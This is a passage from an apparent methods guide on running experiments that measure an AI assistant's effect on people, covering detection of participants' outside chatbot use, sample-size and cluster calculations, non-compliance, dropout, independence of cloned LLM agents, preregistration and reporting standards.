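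Partial help from a chatbot is harder to detect, and probably more common. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded typing and pasting in surveys of 250 people. They suspected LLM use in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but couldn't confirm any individual case. They asked 50 of the Prolific participants not to use AI, and none appeared to. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data.

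Copying or pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, but people also copy text to translate it or look it up. Judging the text is no more reliable. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that text detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than chance when an agent imitated a whole person.

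Researchers disagree about what to do with suspicious answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 researchers reported seeing LLM-written responses; 57% of them excluded the responses and 14% kept them without special treatment. In an experiment, screening people before random assignment is safest, because the checking assistant might itself lead people to paste more text, and a later test could then exclude more people from one group than from the other. If the researcher also tests people during the session, the report should give the results with and without those who failed.

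### How many people the study needs

The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the study has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With p₁ as the catch rate without the assistant and p₂ as the rate with it, the number of people per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 65%, n is 7.85 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or 167 people per group.

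Many studies are far smaller. The median user study at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, had 20 participants, according to a 2016 review cited in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026). With ten people per group, the seller would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the assistant's effect.

The 167 applies if the researcher assigns individual people who don't influence one another. Assigning tasks, teams or whole workplaces changes the number.

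| What the researcher randomises | People needed | Carry-over | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks: everyone reviews one faulty booking with the assistant and one without | 117 in total | High, because people learn what to check | Same as for people |
| People | 167 per group | None between conditions | High if participants talk to each other |
| Teams of four | 217 per group | None between conditions | Low unless teams talk to each other |
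| Sites with 50 staff | 983 per group | None between conditions | Lowest |

Randomising tasks needs the fewest people because each person serves as their own comparison. The figure of 117 assumes a correlation of 0.3 between a person's two results. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) used repeated randomisation to get useful results from only 25 students over five weeks. Students found practice more useful when they both received AI feedback and reflected on individual things they had said.

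People who start with the assistant take what they learned into the unaided task, which makes the assistant look less useful. Randomising the order doesn't remove this carry-over, because some people still start with the assistant. Analysing only the first task avoids it, but the study then needs as many people as one that randomly assigns each person to work either with or without the assistant.

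### Teams and sites

If colleagues discuss their work, the researcher can put whole teams in the same condition. Team members tend to get similar results, so a fourth member adds less information than a stranger would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of all variation that lies between teams. With m people per team, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

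design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For teams of four and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.3, so the seller needs 217 people per group instead of 167. Rounding up to whole teams makes that 55 teams, or 220 people. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) also counted its sample in teams. Its 236 complete groups gave about 40 independent observations for each condition in its main comparisons.

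Team experiments are also vulnerable to dropout because, as Qian and colleagues note, one person leaving can invalidate the whole group's data. If each person has a 10% chance of leaving, 34% of teams of four will lose somebody. Qian and colleagues' platform, Deliberate Lab, lets researchers keep participants in an online lobby while they read the instructions and answer questions about them. If researchers wait until afterwards to form teams and assign them to conditions, people who give up in the lobby can't bias the comparison.

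Assigning whole sites, such as ticket offices, prevents even more spillover but requires many more people. With 50 people per site and the same correlation, the design effect is 5.9, so the seller needs 983 people per group, spread over 20 sites. Larger sites hardly help, because at this correlation a site of any size provides no more information than ten independent people. The seller would need at least 17 sites per group even if each employed thousands. At a correlation of 0.02, seven 50-person sites per group would meet the calculated sample size, but one unusually strict manager could change the result.

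One of Paskov's interviewees pointed out that companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once, so a staggered launch creates a comparison group at little extra cost. The company should randomize the order if it can. Otherwise the most enthusiastic offices may go first, and their enthusiasm will look like an effect of the tool.

### When people ignore their assignment

Some participants will not follow their assignment. Suppose that 20% of the control group paste the bookings into their own chatbot, which helps them as much as the assistant would, and 10% of the treatment group ignore the assistant. The share of people who use AI is then 90% in the treatment group and 20% in the control group, a difference of 70 points instead of 100. The control group catches 53% of the errors instead of 50%, and the treatment group catches 63.5% instead of 65%, so the measured effect shrinks in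 proportion, from 15 points to 10.5.

Detecting this smaller effect takes 217 / 0.7², or about 440 people per group and 880 in total, compared with 334 in total in the first calculation. If 15% of participants are likely to drop out, the seller would need to start with about 520 per group. Blocking outside chatbots may therefore be cheaper than recruiting more people.

An intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did. Here it gives 10.5 points. Dividing by 0.7 gives 15 points, which estimates the effect on compliers, the people who use AI if they are given the assistant and don't use it otherwise. This relies on the same assumptions as the earlier example of the auto-approval default. It doesn't restore the lost power, because the margin of error is divided by 0.7 too.

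If customers can already use their own chatbots, 10.5 points is the better forecast of what the seller will gain by offering the assistant. The 15-point figure is closer to what a researcher wants to know about AI checking itself.

The law exam shows that the complier estimate can be unreliable. Training raised LLM use by 15 percentage points and grades by 0.27 points. If it helped only by persuading more students to use the LLM, each additional user gained an average of 0.27 / 0.15 = 1.8 grade points, or roughly two letter grades. That seems implausibly large. Chance may have inflated the result, or the training may have helped students in other ways. Chen and Bao used a more elaborate method, principal stratification, to separate the effect of more students using the LLM from that of students using it better. Their estimates suggested that the gain came mainly from more students using it,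 but the confidence intervals were wide.

### When one group loses more people

Dropout lowers power in any study, but it causes bias if the groups lose different kinds of people. In one study in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), researchers excluded 209 of 551 participants. The three conditions with AI support lost 38, 19 and 9 people, and the one without support lost 143, more than half of its members. Each condition ended with about 85 people. The researchers judged that fully random assignment throughout would cost too much, because they had to replace so many people in one condition. Replacing the people lost restores a condition's size, but those who remain may still be unusually able or patient.

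The seller can work out how much the people who don't finish might matter. Suppose 200 people start in each group. In the control group, 160 finish and 80 of them catch the error. In the treatment group, 180 finish and 117 of them catch it. The rates among finishers are therefore 50% and 65%.

- If all 40 missing controls would have caught the error and all 20 missing treated participants would have missed it, the rates are 60% and 58.5%, and the assistant does slightly worse than nothing.
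- If the missing people would have done the opposite, the rates are 40% and 68.5%, and the assistant adds 28.5 points.

Neither extreme is likely, but the calculation shows that the result depends on who left. Researchers should record when and why people leave, and try to get at least the main outcome from them. Dropout can itself be a result. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* records it as a sign of how much participants value the resources they were given.

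### Copies of one model are not separate subjects

Groups of agents raise the same problem as teams of people. A researcher could ask 1,000 copies of one model to review a booking and estimate very precisely how often that model, with that prompt, catches the error. But the researcher would learn little about other models, and nothing about people, because all 1,000 answers come from one model.

Copies that talk to one another may not even be independent samples of that model. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested this in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. Each run had eight clones with the same model, system prompt and settings. The clones had to divide a budget, either for community grants or for retraining workers. Half received a private brief that favoured one set of values, and half received a different brief. They then talked in pairs for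 30 rounds. In the comparison condition, clones received the same briefs but never talked.

Before and after, each clone answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. Zheng and colleagues added up how much each clone's scores changed on five traits, then averaged the totals over the clones in a run.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Movement, community grants | Movement, worker retraining |
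|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Brief and the same number of model calls, alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Brief only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Conversation increased the movement by about 0.92 and 0.91, or 0.18 points per trait (p = 0.0008 and 0.0039, counting each run as one observation). But clones that wrote to themselves for the same number of model calls showed about three quarters of that increase, and their remaining difference from the clones that talked was not statistically significant. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from having a long history, with or without a partner.

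The clones' answers can also change without clones in the same run becoming alike. The intraclass correlation measures that similarity more directly, and it ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At 0.13, the design effect is 1.91, so eight clones carry about as much information as four independent ones. At −0.08, there is no sign of similarity. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few runs. Zheng and colleagues' advice to treat each run as one observation is still right, because clones in a run share a history and a researcher can't know in advance how much it will matter.

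A participant who supervises five agents provides one observation, not five. If an agent remembers what earlier participants told it, the researcher should either reset its memory between participants or analyse everyone who used it as one cluster.

### Registering the plan

Before collecting data, researchers should publicly register the main outcome, the sample size, the exclusion rules and the analysis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026), for example, examined 20 metrics and found a significant difference between groups on one, which it attributed to participants' AI literacy. Twenty independent tests would have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result even if no real differences existed. Naming one metric in advance as the main outcome would have made the finding easier to judge.

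Exclusion rules should cover the use of outside AI. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) recruited 502 people and removed 16 under registered criteria, two of them for admitting unauthorised AI use. It aimed for 100 people per group, above the calculated minimum of about 78, to allow for exclusions. A study of agents should also register how it will respond if the provider changes the model partway through.

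Researchers may depart from their plan if they report the change. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* planned to base its sample size on the effect in a pilot, but that effect was so close to zero that detecting it would have required an unrealistic number of people. The researchers instead chose the smallest difference they considered important, 5% of the money each player could contribute, and tested whether the true difference was smaller than that. The ticket seller could do the same by deciding beforehand that a gain of under five points would not justify paying for the assistant. A non-significant result alone would not show that the gain was that small.

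### What the report must state

Readers will often judge a study after its model has been withdrawn, when nobody can rerun it. One of Paskov's interviewees said that published summaries of uplift studies often leave out basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran one of their secondary models, from DeepSeek, under different version names with and without conversation, and did not record the exact versions. Readers therefore can't tell how much of that model's result came from conversation.

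A report on an experiment with agents should state:

- **The agent:** the exact model version, settings, prompts, tools, memory and scaffold code, with the dates of the sessions and any changes during them.
- **Its ability:** how often the agent completes the study's tasks without a person, and what kinds of mistakes it makes.
- **What people experienced:** the instructions, screens, time limits, payment and training, with full transcripts if participants consented to sharing them.
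- **The comparison:** what the control group could use, how the researchers enforced the rules, and how many people in each group used AI.
- **The participants:** where and when the researchers recruited them, their skill with AI before the study, and how many failed tests for AI-written answers.
- **The assignment:** what the researchers randomised, how many units each condition had, and how similar people within a unit were.
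- **The losses:** how many people in each group were assigned, started, finished and entered the analysis, and why the others did not.
- **The results:** the registered plan and every departure from it, all the outcomes measured, and the intention-to-treat estimate with its confidence interval.

Research platforms such as Deliberate Lab collect much of this automatically. Some details may have to stay private for security or commercial reasons. One interviewee recommended that, before the study starts, researchers sign a contract with the developer that secures their right to publish.

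The seller should also keep the sandbox and the bookings with seeded errors. Another researcher could then run a newer assistant on the same bookings and see how much better it is at finding the errors. Measuring the newer assistant's effect on customers would still require new participants.
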